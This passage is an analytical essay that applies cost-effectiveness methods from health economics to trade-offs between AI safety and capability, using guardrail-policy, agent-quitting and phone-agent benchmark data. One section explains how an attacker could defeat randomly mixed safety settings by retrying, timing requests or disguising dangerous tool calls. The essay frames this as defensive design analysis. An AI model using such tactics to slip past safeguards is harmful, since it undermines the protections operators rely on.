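The labels "dominant" and "dominated" prevent the worst misreadings, but they don't show how large the differences are. A model that is safer by 0.1 points and one that is safer by 50 both count as dominant if neither loses capability. *Trial-based economic evaluations of non-drug interventions* combined results from many trials, some of which had reported only "Dominates" or "Dominated". For those trials, it calculated the ratio from the mean differences in cost and health and placed the results on the plane by quadrant. This was possible because the trials had published both differences. An AI developer who calls a model "dominant" should likewise publish the differences in capability and safety.

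### A stopping rule for self-improving models

The sign problem affects a rule that Sahoo and colleagues propose for deciding when a model should stop revising its own work. Their rule uses the change from one cycle to the next:

incremental ratio = change in quality ÷ change in Goal Drift Index

Drift counts as lost alignment here, as in the CAR. A large ratio is a reason to continue, while a "small or negative" one is a reason to stop or return to an earlier version, on the grounds that the model has drifted without improving.

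A negative ratio can also mean that quality rose while drift fell, which is the best possible result. With illustrative numbers, the four kinds of cycle look like this:

| Change in quality | Change in drift | Ratio | Action under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.02 | +0.01 | 2 | Continue, if 2 counts as large |
| +0.02 | −0.01 | −2 | Stop or roll back |
| −0.02 | +0.01 | −2 | Stop or roll back |
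| −0.02 | −0.01 | 2 | Continue, if 2 counts as large |

The rule gives the right answer for the cycle where quality fell and drift rose, but the wrong one for the cycle where both measures improved. It is also misleading when quality and drift both fall, because a bigger loss of quality makes the ratio larger. If quality dropped by 0.10 and drift by 0.01, the ratio would be 10, which would look like a strong reason to continue.

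Falling drift was common in the experiment. Sahoo and colleagues fitted a straight line to the drift in each of their 189 tasks and found a flat or falling trend over the whole run in 121. They don't report how many individual cycles combined rising quality with falling drift. But a run with a falling trend must include some cycles in which drift fell, and average quality rose on all three types of task, so cycles with both were probably not rare. Average drift also levelled off after three to five cycles, and from then on small changes in drift could decide the sign of the ratio.

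Sahoo and colleagues suggest adding a small constant to the denominator, but only to keep the ratio stable when drift barely changes. Adding 0.001 to a change of −0.01 leaves it negative. A floor that replaced every value below 0.001 with 0.001 would at least give the ratio the same sign as the change in quality. The cycle that improved on both measures would then score 20 instead of −2. However, a large fall in drift would count no more than a tiny one.

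None of this affected the published results, because the experiment's stopping rules didn't include the ratio. A run ended when quality had barely changed for three cycles, drift passed 0.44, the risk of losing earlier gains grew too high, an answer met none of its constraints, or the cycles ran out. Each rule uses only one quantity, so a fall in drift can't make a gain in quality look bad. A developer who wanted to keep the ratio could calculate it only when quality and drift have both risen.

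### Stating the quadrant

That repair suggests a defence of ratios in general: they are safe as long as evaluators state the quadrant. For a decision between one option and its comparator, the defence works. The rules are:

- Safer and less capable: adopt the option if the ratio is below λ.
- Safer and more capable: adopt it.
- More harmful and less capable: reject it.
- More harmful and more capable: adopt it if the ratio is above λ.

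The defence is much weaker when ranking several options. X, Y and Z all lie in the same quadrant, so labelling it would not correct their order. The labels also change with the comparator, so they are of little use to a reader who is replacing a different model. Among the six models compared with Qwen3.6-Plus, quadrant labels would immediately expose Llama 3.3, but they would still mark GLM-5.1 and the two Claude models as dominant. Those three models' ratios of −0.63, −0.29 and −0.28 give no reason to prefer any of them. A buyer choosing between GLM-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has to compare them directly.

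## Average ratios, incremental ratios and ranking

Choosing Claude Sonnet 4.6 over GLM-5.1 lowers task completion by 8.9 points and the rate of unsafe episodes by 15.2 points. That is 0.59 points of completion lost for each point of harm avoided, so Sonnet is the better choice if λ is above 0.59.

The 0.59 is an incremental ratio, which is the extra loss divided by the extra gain in moving from one option to the next best alternative. An average ratio divides an option's total loss by its total gain, both counted from the same starting point. ("Average" here means that the loss is spread over the whole gain, not averaged over tasks.) The two ratios are the same with one option and one comparator, but differ when there are several options, such as increasingly strict safeguards.

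### Five guardrail policies

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, tested a permission layer that sits between an agent, or any other program, and its tools. The layer intercepts each tool call and then allows it, blocks it, alters it or asks a person to approve it. They compared five settings, each stricter than the last:

- P0 enforces nothing.
- P1 checks that calls have the right format.
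- P2 adds lists of permitted and forbidden tools.
- P3 adds limits on what a call may contain, such as which folders it can touch, and on the number and cost of calls.
- P4 adds approval for high-risk calls and strips secrets from outputs.

Sigdel and Baral used scripts, not a language model, to replay fixed sequences of tool calls. They made about a fifth of the eligible calls unsafe, for instance by pointing a delete command outside the project folder, and added faults such as timeouts to some runs. They ran each setting 45 times, for a total of 225 runs.

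| Setting | Unsafe calls blocked | Task success | Average ratio | Incremental ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0, P1 and P2 | 0 | 0.356 | – | – |
| P3 | 0.597 | 0.133 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| P4 | 0.681 | 0.067 | 0.42 | 0.79 |

Compared with no enforcement, P4 loses 0.289 of task success and blocks 0.681 of the unsafe calls, so its average ratio is 0.289 ÷ 0.681 = 0.42. Compared with P3, it loses 0.066 more and blocks 0.084 more, so its incremental ratio is 0.79.

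Suppose λ is 0.5. P4's average ratio is below that, so a developer who wanted the strictest policy that passes would adopt it. But moving from P3 to P4 lowers task success by 0.066, and at this λ, blocking another 0.084 of the unsafe calls justifies a loss of only 0.5 × 0.084 = 0.042. The developer should stop at P3. P4 passes on its average ratio only because P3 would block 88% of the same calls with a smaller loss of task success.

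Choosing the policy with the lowest average ratio doesn't work either, because it selects P3 whatever the value of λ. The step up to P4 would be worth taking if λ were 1, and even P3 wouldn't be worth choosing if λ were 0.3.

The 0.79 is based on little data. The published rates imply that 16 of 45 runs succeeded under P0, 6 under P3 and 3 under P4. P3 and P4 didn't differ statistically significantly in success or blocking (p = 0.25 for both). Task success also partly measures compliance, because a run that breaks a policy doesn't count as a success. Sigdel and Baral don't calculate ratios, but their advice is consistent with the incremental ones. They recommend introducing the limits in P3 first and reserving approvals for high-risk actions, because approvals reduce task success and give operators more work.

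### The sixth stool guaiac test

The classic medical example of the difference is the guaiac test for bowel cancer, which detects hidden bleeding in stools using a tree resin that turns black on contact with blood. In the mid-1970s the American Cancer Society recommended testing each sample up to six times, stopping at the first positive result. In 1975 Neuhauser and Lewicki asked in the *New England Journal of Medicine* what the sixth test added.

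They imagined 10,000 people, 72 of whom had cancer, and assumed that each test finds 11 out of 12 of the cancers that earlier tests missed. They also counted the cost of a follow-up X-ray for everyone who tested positive, including the 3% of healthy people who do so by mistake. Baker (1999), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the results test by test:

| Tests | Cancers found in total | Total cost | Average cost per cancer | Incremental cost per cancer |
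|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | $77,550 | $1,175 | $1,175 |
| 2 | 71.5 | $107,756 | $1,507 | $5,492 |
| 3 | 71.9583 | $130,283 | $1,811 | $49,150 |
| 4 | 71.9965 | $148,217 | $2,059 | $469,545 |
| 5 | 71.9997 | $163,255 | $2,267 | $4,724,666 |
| 6 | 72 | $175,749 | $2,441 | $47,104,652 |

Six tests cost an average of $2,441 per cancer found, but the sixth test adds about $12,500 to the total cost and finds only 0.0003 of a cancer, or $47 million per additional cancer. Baker calculates that the sixth test costs $1.25 per person screened and reduces that person's chance of having an undetected cancer by about one in 38 million. Donaldson, Currie and Mitton (2002) use slightly different costs in *Cost effectiveness analysis in health care* and conclude that a health service on a fixed budget should offer fewer rounds and spend the money elsewhere. The American Cancer Society reduced the number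 of tests it recommended after the article came out.

Economists later disputed the figure. Brown and Burrows (1990) subtitled their paper *The sixth stool guaiac test* "$47 Million that never was". In the same issue of the *Journal of Health Economics*, Gatsonis (1990) thought it was time to move on from the debate, in *The long debate on the sixth guaiac test*.

The $47 million figure is fragile because it depends on the assumption that a single test finds 11 out of 12 cancers. If each test found only half of the remaining cancers, the sixth would find 72 ÷ 64 = 1.125 cancers, at about $11,000 per cancer if the test cost roughly the same. The average for all six tests would hardly change, at about $2,500. The sixth test would still cost over four times as much per cancer as the average, so the case for incremental ratios doesn't depend on the $47 million figure. The calculation also assumes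 that the tests are independent. If some tumours rarely bleed, every test will tend to miss them, and the later tests will find even fewer cancers than the table implies.

The basic costs may also have been too low. *Cost of screening for colorectal cancer* (1992) reports that a real community programme spent $15,233 for each colon cancer it found. Prices had risen since 1975, but the paper notes that earlier, less detailed studies had reported much lower figures.

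### Finding the frontier

When there are more than two options, health economists use a standard procedure to decide which ones to compare. In terms of capability and harm, it goes as follows:

1. Put the options in order of capability lost, starting with the most capable.
2. Remove any option that another one dominates.
3. Calculate each remaining option's incremental ratio against the option before it.
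4. If an option's ratio is higher than the next option's, remove it and recalculate. Repeat until the ratios rise all the way down the list.
5. Choose the last option whose ratio is below λ. If there is none, keep the first option.

The options that remain after step 4 form the frontier. In Jia and colleagues' results, GLM-5.1 comes first because it completes the most tasks. Step 2 removes five of the seven models, and Sonnet's ratio against GLM-5.1 is the 0.59 given above.

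Step 4 removes options by extended dominance, meaning that a mixture of two other options beats them but neither does alone. We can illustrate this by adding a made-up policy Q to the guardrail data. Q blocks 0.30 of the unsafe calls and loses 0.17 of task success. P1 and P2 have the same two scores as P0, so we can leave them out.

| Policy | Unsafe calls blocked | Success lost | Ratio with Q included | Ratio after removing Q |
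|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Q | 0.300 | 0.170 | 0.57 | – |
| P3 | 0.597 | 0.223 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| P4 | 0.681 | 0.289 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

No policy dominates Q, since P3 blocks more unsafe calls but loses more task success, and P0 loses less task success but blocks no unsafe calls. Step 4 still removes Q because its ratio of 0.57 is higher than P3's 0.18. A developer who applied P3 to half of all tasks and left the rest unrestricted would block about 0.30 of the unsafe calls, as Q does, but lose 0.11 of task success instead of 0.17.

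Removing Q is right even if such a mixture is impossible, provided that λ is the same for every unit of harm. Q beats P0 only if λ is above 0.57 and beats P3 only if λ is below 0.18, so no value of λ lets it beat both.

A hard limit on capability lost changes this. Suppose a developer refuses to lose more than 0.20 of task success. P3 alone would exceed that limit, but sending 90% of tasks through it would not, and would block 0.54 of the unsafe calls, far more than Q does. If the developer can't mix policies, Q is the best option. Graves, McKinnon and colleagues (2005), in *Re-interpreting the data on the cost and effectiveness of population screening*, similarly argue that extended dominance matters only when the decision-maker can't afford the better option for everyone.

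Graves and colleagues also applied the procedure to an Australian study by Bolin, who had compared 13 ways of screening for bowel cancer with existing practice. Bolin used average ratios and a threshold equal to about A$65,000 per life-year gained. Four of the options are enough to show what went wrong (costs are in 2002 Australian dollars):

| Screening option | Cost (millions) | Life-years gained | Average ratio | Result of the procedure |
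|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stool test every year | 230.2 | 4,447 | $51,755 | Extendedly dominated |
| Barium X-ray every 3 years | 307.9 | 6,184 | $49,792 | On the frontier at $49,792 |
| Colonoscopy every 5 years | 360.3 | 6,181 | $58,286 | Dominated |
| Yearly stool test and 3-yearly X-ray | 424.9 | 7,020 | $60,529 | On the frontier at $139,952 |

All four pass Bolin's threshold on their average ratios, but only the X-ray every three years passes on its incremental ratio. Colonoscopy every five years costs A$52 million more than the X-rays and gains three fewer life-years. The figures in the table assume that a cancer stays detectable and curable for five years. If that period is ten years, five screening options are on the frontier instead of two, but colonoscopy still isn't one of them. Graves and colleagues estimated that, across the two assumptions, Bolin's recommendation of colonoscopy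 would waste A$17 million to A$87 million a year and lose 33 to 1,322 life-years.

A drawback of the procedure is that removing an option means recalculating the ratio of the next one. Bilcke and Beutels (2022), in *Generating, Presenting, and Interpreting Cost-Effectiveness Results in the Context of Uncertainty*, point out that net benefit needs only one figure per option, because two options can be compared by subtracting their figures.

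The procedure also finds the best option without ranking the others, which Paulden (2020), in *Calculating and Interpreting ICERs and Net Benefit*, treats as a separate task. For example, P3 would dominate a policy that blocks 0.59 of the unsafe calls and loses 0.23 of task success, so step 2 would remove that policy. Yet at λ = 0.5 it would be a better choice than P4, and a developer who couldn't use P3 should adopt it. Someone who had only the final frontier wouldn't know it existed.

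Finally, an incremental ratio describes the trade-off over a whole step between two options, not the trade-off from going a little further in the same direction. *On the margins of health economics*, part of a debate about how England's health service should judge new treatments, criticises economists for confusing the two. P4 switches on approvals and the removal of secrets together, so 0.79 is the ratio for both changes combined. Its approval rule gives each call a risk score based on the tool, the call's contents and the context, and requires approval when the score reaches a set level. Raising that level would create policies between P3 and P4, some of which might block most of the extra calls while giving up much less capability.

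### Mixing settings when someone is attacking

In medicine, a mixture gives only some patients the better treatment, which Graves and colleagues note is a problem for equal access. An AI provider can mix more easily by sending each task to one of two settings at random. Over many tasks, the share of unsafe calls blocked and the success rate are both weighted averages of the two settings' values, as long as nobody changes their behaviour in response.

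That is a reasonable assumption for accidents. A faulty script that deletes the wrong folder doesn't look for the weaker setting, but an attacker might. The rules in Sigdel and Baral's permission layer always give the same answer to the same call, so P3 will block a forbidden command however often someone sends it. If half of all tasks go through P0 at random, the same command has a 50% chance of getting through on the first try and a 97% chance of getting through at least once in five tries. An attacker who can tell which setting is in force can wait for P0, and then the mixture offers no protection.

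Assigning each account permanently to one setting would stop people from retrying, but not from opening new accounts. It would also mean that only customers on the stricter setting had tasks fail because of it. A better method is to choose the setting according to risk, as P4's approval rule does. This can beat a random mixture because it applies the strict treatment only to the calls that need it, though attackers may learn to make dangerous calls look routine. Sigdel and Baral didn't test this, since their unsafe calls came from a fixed program that couldn't adapt, but they warn that a capable attacker could get past simple pattern checks.

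Extended dominance that relies on mixing is therefore weaker evidence against a safety setting than against a medical treatment. A developer who expects attacks should compare the settings that could be used on their own, and test any mixture separately as a new option.

### When ranking by ratio gives the best total

Ranking options by their ratios isn't always a mistake. Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1973), in *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation*, set out the conditions under which it produces the greatest total benefit. Their example is a government agency with a budget of 70 and five possible projects. They divide benefit by cost, so a higher ratio is better:

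| Project | Net benefit | Cost | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 100 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 30 | 40 | 0.75 |

The agency works down the list until the money runs out. It carries out projects 4 and 3 in full, which costs 50, and spends the remaining 20 on two-thirds of project 2. The total benefit is 40 + 100 + 40 = 180, and no other way of spending 70 does better. Weinstein and Zeckhauser call 2.0, the ratio of the last project funded, the critical ratio. Its inverse, 0.5 units of cost per unit of benefit, is the equivalent ICER threshold.

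This works because the agency has one fixed budget, the projects don't affect each other, and the agency can carry out any fraction of a project, with cost and benefit scaling in proportion. If it had to carry out each project whole or not at all, working down the list until the next project didn't fit the budget would yield 140, even though projects 2 and 3 together cost exactly 70 and yield 160.

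If the agency could choose only one project, ranking by ratio would wrongly select Project 4, which has the best ratio but a benefit of only 40. Project 3 is also within the budget and has a benefit of 100. Choosing one model from several is similar, because a buyer who picks the model with the best ratio usually can't use the capability saved to remove more harm with a second model.

The other conditions often fail too. Returns aren't constant in the guardrail data, where the step to P4 loses about twice as much capability per unit of harm avoided as the step to P3. Safeguards also affect each other. Two filters that each block 60% of unsafe calls will together block 84% if their mistakes are independent, but only 60% if they catch the same calls. The second filter's ratio therefore depends on whether the first is in place.

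Some decisions in AI come close to the textbook case. A developer might have dozens of narrow safeguards for a single model, each aimed at a different kind of misuse, and a limit on how much the whole set may reduce the model's usefulness. If the safeguards barely overlap and each takes up little of that limit, then adopting them in order of harm avoided per unit of capability lost will reduce harm by nearly as much as the limit allows. When these conditions don't hold, *Mathematical programming for the efficient allocation of health care resources* (1996) shows that standard optimisation methods can replace the ranked list. These methods can handle programmes that affect each other, can't be divided or have returns that vary with scale. They can also include ethical constraints and calculate how much benefit is lost by imposing them.

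### Oregon's first priority list

In the late 1980s, the US state of Oregon set out to rank treatments by ratio to decide which ones Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, should cover. A commission of doctors, a nurse, a social worker and members of the public used survey results to estimate each treatment's health benefit, then divided the treatment's cost by that benefit. These were average ratios, because each treatment was compared with no treatment. The state would then pay for every treatment ranked above a line set by the budget.

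Hadorn's *Oregon priority setting process* discusses the state's ranking of health services as a real-life case of traditional cost-effectiveness theory. Weinstein and Stason had argued that ranking by cost per unit of benefit would yield the most health for any given budget. But under Oregon's first list, the state might have paid for tooth caps and not for emergency surgery for appendicitis. Oregon withdrew the list after widespread criticism.

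To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a tooth cap costs $40 and brings 0.1 QALYs, and an operation for appendicitis costs $5,000 and brings 10 QALYs. The cap costs $400 per QALY and the operation $500, so the cap ranks higher although the operation does the patient a hundred times as much good.

The ranking may still have been right by its own standard. Treatments for teeth and for appendicitis aren't alternatives for the same patient, and a state can pay for any number of each, so Weinstein and Zeckhauser's conditions roughly hold. In the invented example, $5,000 would buy 125 caps, which together bring 12.5 QALYs, more than the operation does. Someone who accepts that QALYs add up across patients should accept the ranking. Many people don't, because they think saving a life matters more than any number of slightly better teeth. This disagreement is about how to measure benefit and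 would remain even with perfect data.

The commission started again with a method that relied more on public values and its own judgment. It grouped treatments into broad categories, and within each category it used cost only to break ties. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), the new list ranked 709 procedures, with treatment for bacterial pneumonia at the top and treatment for babies born without brains at the bottom.

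### League tables and leaderboards

A cost-effectiveness league table ranks treatments for different diseases by their cost per QALY or per life-year, usually with figures from separate studies. These figures may not all be the same kind of ratio. Graves and colleagues found that of three Australian studies of bowel-cancer screening, one reported incremental ratios, one reported average ratios, and one reported both but based its conclusions on the averages. A table that copied the headline figures would rank the options partly by which kind of ratio each study used.

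Donaldson and colleagues have a more basic objection to using ratios this way. A low ICER doesn't show where the money will come from or what other patients will lose. Their example is alteplase, a heart-attack drug that cost $32,678 per life-year gained compared with an older drug. Its supporters called it cost-effective "by customary criteria", but giving it to everyone suitable in the United States would have cost about $500 million a year. Donaldson and colleagues also looked at 46 relevant articles from four leading medical journals. In 32 of them, the researchers called a more effective but more expensive treatment cost-effective or recommended its use. The researchers didn't acknowledge in any of the 46 that someone would have to find the extra money.

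AI leaderboards that rank models or safeguards by a ratio of capability to harm would have both problems. Developers measure their ratios from different starting points. A company that begins with a very unsafe model can report a large fall in harm for a small loss of capability, and still end up with a worse product than a competitor whose model was fairly safe from the start.

A ratio also doesn't reflect scale. A filter that blocks 1% of unsafe calls and loses 0.1 percentage points of task success would have a ratio of 0.10. It would rank well above P3, which has a ratio of 0.37 but blocks almost 60 times as many unsafe calls. A developer could therefore improve a safeguard's rank by removing every rule except the one with the lowest ratio. The frontier procedure also puts the filter ahead of P3, but only as the first step. The incremental ratio from the filter to P3 is 0.38, so a developer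 with a λ of 0.5 would take that step as well.

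## Small denominators and uncertain ratios

The filter with a ratio of 0.10 blocks only 1% of unsafe calls. Suppose several reruns of the test all show a loss of 0.1 percentage points of task success, but the share of unsafe calls blocked varies a little:

| Unsafe calls blocked (points) | Success lost (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0 | 0.1 | Undefined |
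| −0.01 | 0.1 | −10 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | −1 |

The results with ratios of 10 and −10 are almost identical, since in both cases the filter slightly reduces capability and has almost no effect on harm. As harm avoided shrinks towards zero, the ratio rises towards infinity, then jumps to large negative values when harm avoided falls just below zero.

This jump makes the usual measures of uncertainty useless. If harm avoided is normally distributed, a few results will fall extremely close to zero and produce ratios so large that the ratio has no finite mean or variance. A simulation would still produce a standard deviation, but its size would depend on how close to zero the nearest run fell.

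An ordinary error bar doesn't account for the jump because it is calculated by approximating the ratio with a straight line near the estimate. In a chapter of *Statistical Methods for Cost-Effectiveness Research* (Briggs, 2003), the biostatistician Daniel Heitjan reported simulations of trials with 50 patients per group. When the difference in effect was far from zero, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true ratio 95% of the time. In the case closest to zero, it did so only 56% of the time.

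### The defibrillator trial

The Canadian trial of implantable defibrillators shows what happens with real data. Briggs and colleagues analysed its first 430 patients, 212 with the device and 218 on the drug:

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | C$49,115 | C$41,597 to C$56,593 |
| Extra life (years) | 0.23 | −0.12 to 0.57 |
| Cost per life-year gained | C$213,543 | Limits of C$86,800 and C$−408,000 |

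The device clearly costs more, but it might shorten life. The limits for the ratio look odd because the second is negative, and the estimate of C$213,543 doesn't lie between them.

The interval contains every value *outside* the two limits. It runs from C$86,800 through C$213,543 to infinity, then from minus infinity up to C$−408,000. On the cost-effectiveness plane, these values form a single wedge. A line through the origin sweeps out the wedge by starting at a slope of C$86,800 and turning anticlockwise past the vertical axis until its slope is C$−408,000. It stops in the upper left quadrant, where the device costs more and shortens life.

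Dividing the extra cost by each end of the interval for extra life gives nearly the same limits. A gain of 0.57 years gives about C$86,000 per life-year, and a loss of 0.12 years gives about −C$409,000. This shortcut works here only because the cost is known much more precisely than the effect.

The device costs at least C$86,800 per life-year gained, with no upper limit because it may not extend life at all. The data are strong enough to reject the device at a λ of C$80,000 but not quite at C$100,000, although the best estimate is more than C$200,000 per life-year.

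A trial can easily be too small to detect a worthwhile benefit, so Briggs and colleagues reject treating a statistically insignificant difference in survival as zero and choosing the cheaper option. Here, the data are compatible with nearly seven extra months of life.

The ratio is easier to estimate for patients who have more to gain. It was C$65,195 for those with at least two of three risk factors (older age, a weak heart and severe symptoms) and C$916,659 for the rest. If the device cost about C$49,000 extra in both groups, the lower-risk patients would have gained only 20 days. For patients with all three factors, the estimate was C$23,300. Briggs and colleagues calculated that a new trial would need only 60 such patients per group for a 90% chance of showing that the ratio was below C$100,000.

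### Fieller's method and the bootstrap

Fieller's method, which produced the limits above, avoids dividing by the uncertain effect. Let C be the estimated difference in cost (or capability lost) and E the estimated difference in effect (or harm avoided). It works as follows:

1. Pick a possible value R for the true ratio. If R is right, then C − R × E should be zero apart from chance.
2. Calculate the variance of C − R × E, which is var(C) + R² var(E) − 2R cov(E, C).
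3. Keep R if C − R × E is within 1.96 standard errors of zero.

The limits are the values of R that only just pass. With z = 1.96, they solve this quadratic equation:

R²[E² − z² var(E)] − 2R[E × C − z² cov(E, C)] + [C² − z² var(C)] = 0

If the difference in effect is statistically significant, the first bracket is positive and the interval lies between the two solutions, as usual. In the defibrillator trial, the bracket is negative because the difference of 0.23 years is less than 1.96 standard errors (0.345 years), so the interval lies outside the solutions. With the published figures and no covariance, the solutions are about C$84,000 and −C$425,000. A modest positive correlation between cost and survival would explain the small remaining gap from the published limits.

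When both differences are small compared with their errors, the equation may have no solution, in which case the data don't rule out any ratio. This probably applies to the step from P3 to P4 in Sigdel and Baral's guardrail tests, where neither difference was significant. If those two differences are roughly normal and uncorrelated, the 95% interval for their ratio contains every number.

The bootstrap replaces the normal distribution with repeated sampling from the data:

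1. Draw patients at random from each group, with replacement, until each new group is as large as the original. Keep each patient's cost and effect together.
2. Calculate the differences in mean cost and mean effect between the new groups, and plot them on the plane.
3. Repeat at least 1,000 times, put the ratios in order, and cut off 2.5% at each end.

For the defibrillator, this gave limits of C$88,200 and C$−491,000, close to Fieller's. In the last step, Briggs and colleagues ranked the negative ratios above the highest positive ones, because the negative ratios came from samples in which the device cost more and shortened life. Sorting them as ordinary numbers would give an interval from roughly C$−1.7 million to C$2.1 million (holding the extra cost at its mean). That interval would include C$20,000 per life-year, which is inconsistent with the data, and exclude the possibility that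 the device makes almost no difference to survival.

For AI benchmarks, the natural unit to resample is the task, keeping both models' results on each task together. If a model has no unsafe episodes, every resample will also have none, so the bootstrap will show no uncertainty in the harm rate. But a model with no unsafe episodes in 224 could still have a true rate of about 1.3%.

### The probability of each quadrant

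In *Bayesian estimation of cost-effectiveness ratios from clinical trials*, Heitjan, Moskowitz and Whang (1999) proposed reporting the probability that an option falls in each quadrant of the plane. Their method simulates many plausible pairs of true differences, given the data and any prior beliefs, and counts how many land in each quadrant. It then computes a separate interval for the ratio in each quadrant of interest.

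Heitjan's chapter in Briggs's collection applies this to a trial of a drug for sepsis. One month later, 84% of patients on the drug were alive, against 56% on placebo, and the drug group cost 1,380 Dutch guilders more per patient. Fieller's 95% interval runs from −108,400 to 55,900 guilders per survivor, which is hard to interpret because it mixes several quadrants. The quadrant probabilities are much clearer. The table adds two other comparisons, with harm avoided as the effect and capability lost as the cost for the AI models:

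| Comparison | Better effect, higher cost | Better effect, lower cost | Worse effect, higher cost | Worse effect, lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis drug against placebo | 59.4% | 39.5% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Defibrillator against drug | About 90% | About 0% | About 10% | About 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 against Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 59% | 1% | 2% |

The sepsis drug almost certainly saves lives, but it is unclear whether it saves money. If it costs more, the 95% interval for the extra cost is 791 to 63,400 guilders per survivor. The defibrillator row is based on p-values from Briggs and colleagues, interpreted as probabilities.

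The last row uses the episode counts from Jia and colleagues' tests and treats episodes as independent and the two scores as unrelated. Sonnet dominates Haiku on the point estimates, but the probability that it actually does is only about 59%. Sonnet is about 97% likely to be safer, so most of the doubt is about capability.

Quadrant probabilities depend on the prior, though it matters little with plenty of data. Quadrant probabilities also don't show whether a trade-off is worth making, because that depends on λ. Acceptability curves account for λ by plotting the probability that an option is worth adopting at each value of λ.

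### Harm rates near zero

Small denominators are common in AI safety tests because good models often do little measurable harm. *CORA* (Feng, Du et al., 2026) tested phone-use agents on 150 tasks designed to lead to harm, such as sharing a password file or approving a payment. GPT-5 carried out a harmful action in 0.40% of steps and Gemini 3 in 0.84%. Including the results for 150 harmless tasks halved both rates, to 0.20% and 0.42%, and the gap between them, because those tasks contain no harm to avoid.

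Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 steps and a model acts harmfully in four of them. A safeguard that lowers capability by 2 points and prevents two of the four harmful steps reduces harm by 0.2 percentage points, so its ratio is 10. If it prevents only one, that single step doubles the ratio to 20. If chance raises the number of harmful steps to five, three more than in the first case, the ratio becomes −20.

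A harder benchmark makes the ratio easier to estimate, just as high-risk patients did for the defibrillator. If the comparator acts harmfully in 40% of cases, even a moderately good safeguard will produce a difference well away from zero. But the result describes the trade-off in difficult cases, and ordinary users may lose as much capability while avoiding far less harm.

### Agents that can quit

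The same problem arises when capability lost is the denominator. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models the same 144 ToolEmu tasks as Plaut and scored safety and helpfulness on the same 0-to-3 scales. In one task, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. A simple prompt gave agents permission to quit, while a more specific one required them to quit in certain situations, such as when no available action was clearly safe.

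Bonagiri and colleagues report that the specific prompt raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by a "negligible" 0.03 on average. Their scores for the individual models confirm both averages:

| Prompt and models | Safety gained | Helpfulness lost | Safety gained ÷ helpfulness lost | Helpfulness lost ÷ safety gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, all 12 | 0.170 | 0.007 | 25.5 | 0.04 |
| Specific, all 12 | 0.395 | 0.029 | 13.5 | 0.07 |
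| Specific, 6 proprietary | 0.639 | 0.099 | 6.5 | 0.15 |
| Specific, 6 open-weight | 0.152 | −0.040 | −3.8 | −0.26 |

The specific prompt's gain of 13.5 points of safety per point of helpfulness lost is very imprecise, because the average helpfulness loss across the 12 models is smaller than its standard error of 0.037. If the loss were one standard error higher, the ratio would be 5.9, while a loss one standard error lower would mean that helpfulness had risen slightly and the ratio was about −49.

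The inverse, helpfulness lost per point of safety gained, is far more stable because its denominator, the safety gain, is more than three standard errors from zero. The same two shifts move it from 0.07 to 0.17 or −0.02. Fieller's method, adjusted for the small number of models, gives a bounded 95% interval of −0.26 to 0.23. For the ratio of safety to helpfulness, the equivalent interval is everything below −3.9 or above 4.3. Both intervals contain the same information, but most readers would find the first much easier to understand.

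These intervals reflect differences between the models tested, several of which are close relatives. They don't include the noise in each model's score, which can matter a lot. Claude 4 Sonnet gained 1.215 points of safety and lost 0.015 of helpfulness, a ratio of 81, while GPT-4o's ratio was only 3.1. But Claude's helpfulness loss was only about two points in total across 144 tasks. If it had scored 3 for helpfulness instead of 0 on one task, its helpfulness would have risen overall.

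The table also gives reason to doubt that the loss is negligible. The six proprietary models, which provided most of the safety gain, lost 0.10 of helpfulness on average. The six open-weight models became slightly more helpful, which brought the overall loss down to 0.03. A developer using a proprietary model will probably see a loss closer to 0.10. The prompt still looks worthwhile for those models, since they gained more than six times as much safety as they lost in helpfulness.

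### What to do with a zero

One common fix is to add a small constant to the denominator, as Sahoo and colleagues suggest for their ratio of quality gained to drift. They don't give a value for the constant, but the result can depend almost entirely on it. If quality rises by 0.01 and drift by 0.0001, a constant of 0.001 gives a ratio of about 9, and a constant of 0.01 gives about 1. The constant can also make the denominator zero, as when 0.001 is added to a change of −0.001.

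The main difficulty is measuring such small changes in drift. Sahoo and colleagues put the uncertainty in each drift score at about ±0.042 on average, so a change of 0.01 between cycles could easily be noise. They recommend smoothing both quantities over several cycles, which reduces the noise, but the ratio still jumps if the smoothed change in drift crosses zero.

A second approach is to treat a small cost as negligible. *Do LLMs Have Values?* describes prompts that change a model's values as "zero-cost" because they don't require retraining. If the cost were literally zero, any prompt with even a slight effect would have an infinite effect per unit of cost. On one validation test, prompting shifted Llama 3.2's score for tradition by 0.191, too little to count as effective, while retraining shifted it by 0.358, which did count. Ranking the two methods by effect per unit of cost would still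 put prompting first.

The paper avoids this mistake by choosing the cheapest method whose effect is large enough. That rule doesn't divide by cost and needs only a rough ordering of the methods. However, the cost of a prompt grows with use, whereas retraining is mostly a one-off expense. An extra instruction of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) adds 20 billion tokens of processing over 100 million requests.

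Calling a loss negligible is reasonable if even the top of its plausible range is too small to matter. For the specific quitting prompt, the 95% interval for the average helpfulness loss runs from −0.05 to 0.11. The average score without the prompt was 1.00, so the loss could be as high as 11%, which many developers would care about.

The third approach is to define the result as zero when the denominator is zero. Feng and colleagues do this for their conditional harm rate:

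conditional harm rate = harmful actions carried out ÷ all actions carried out

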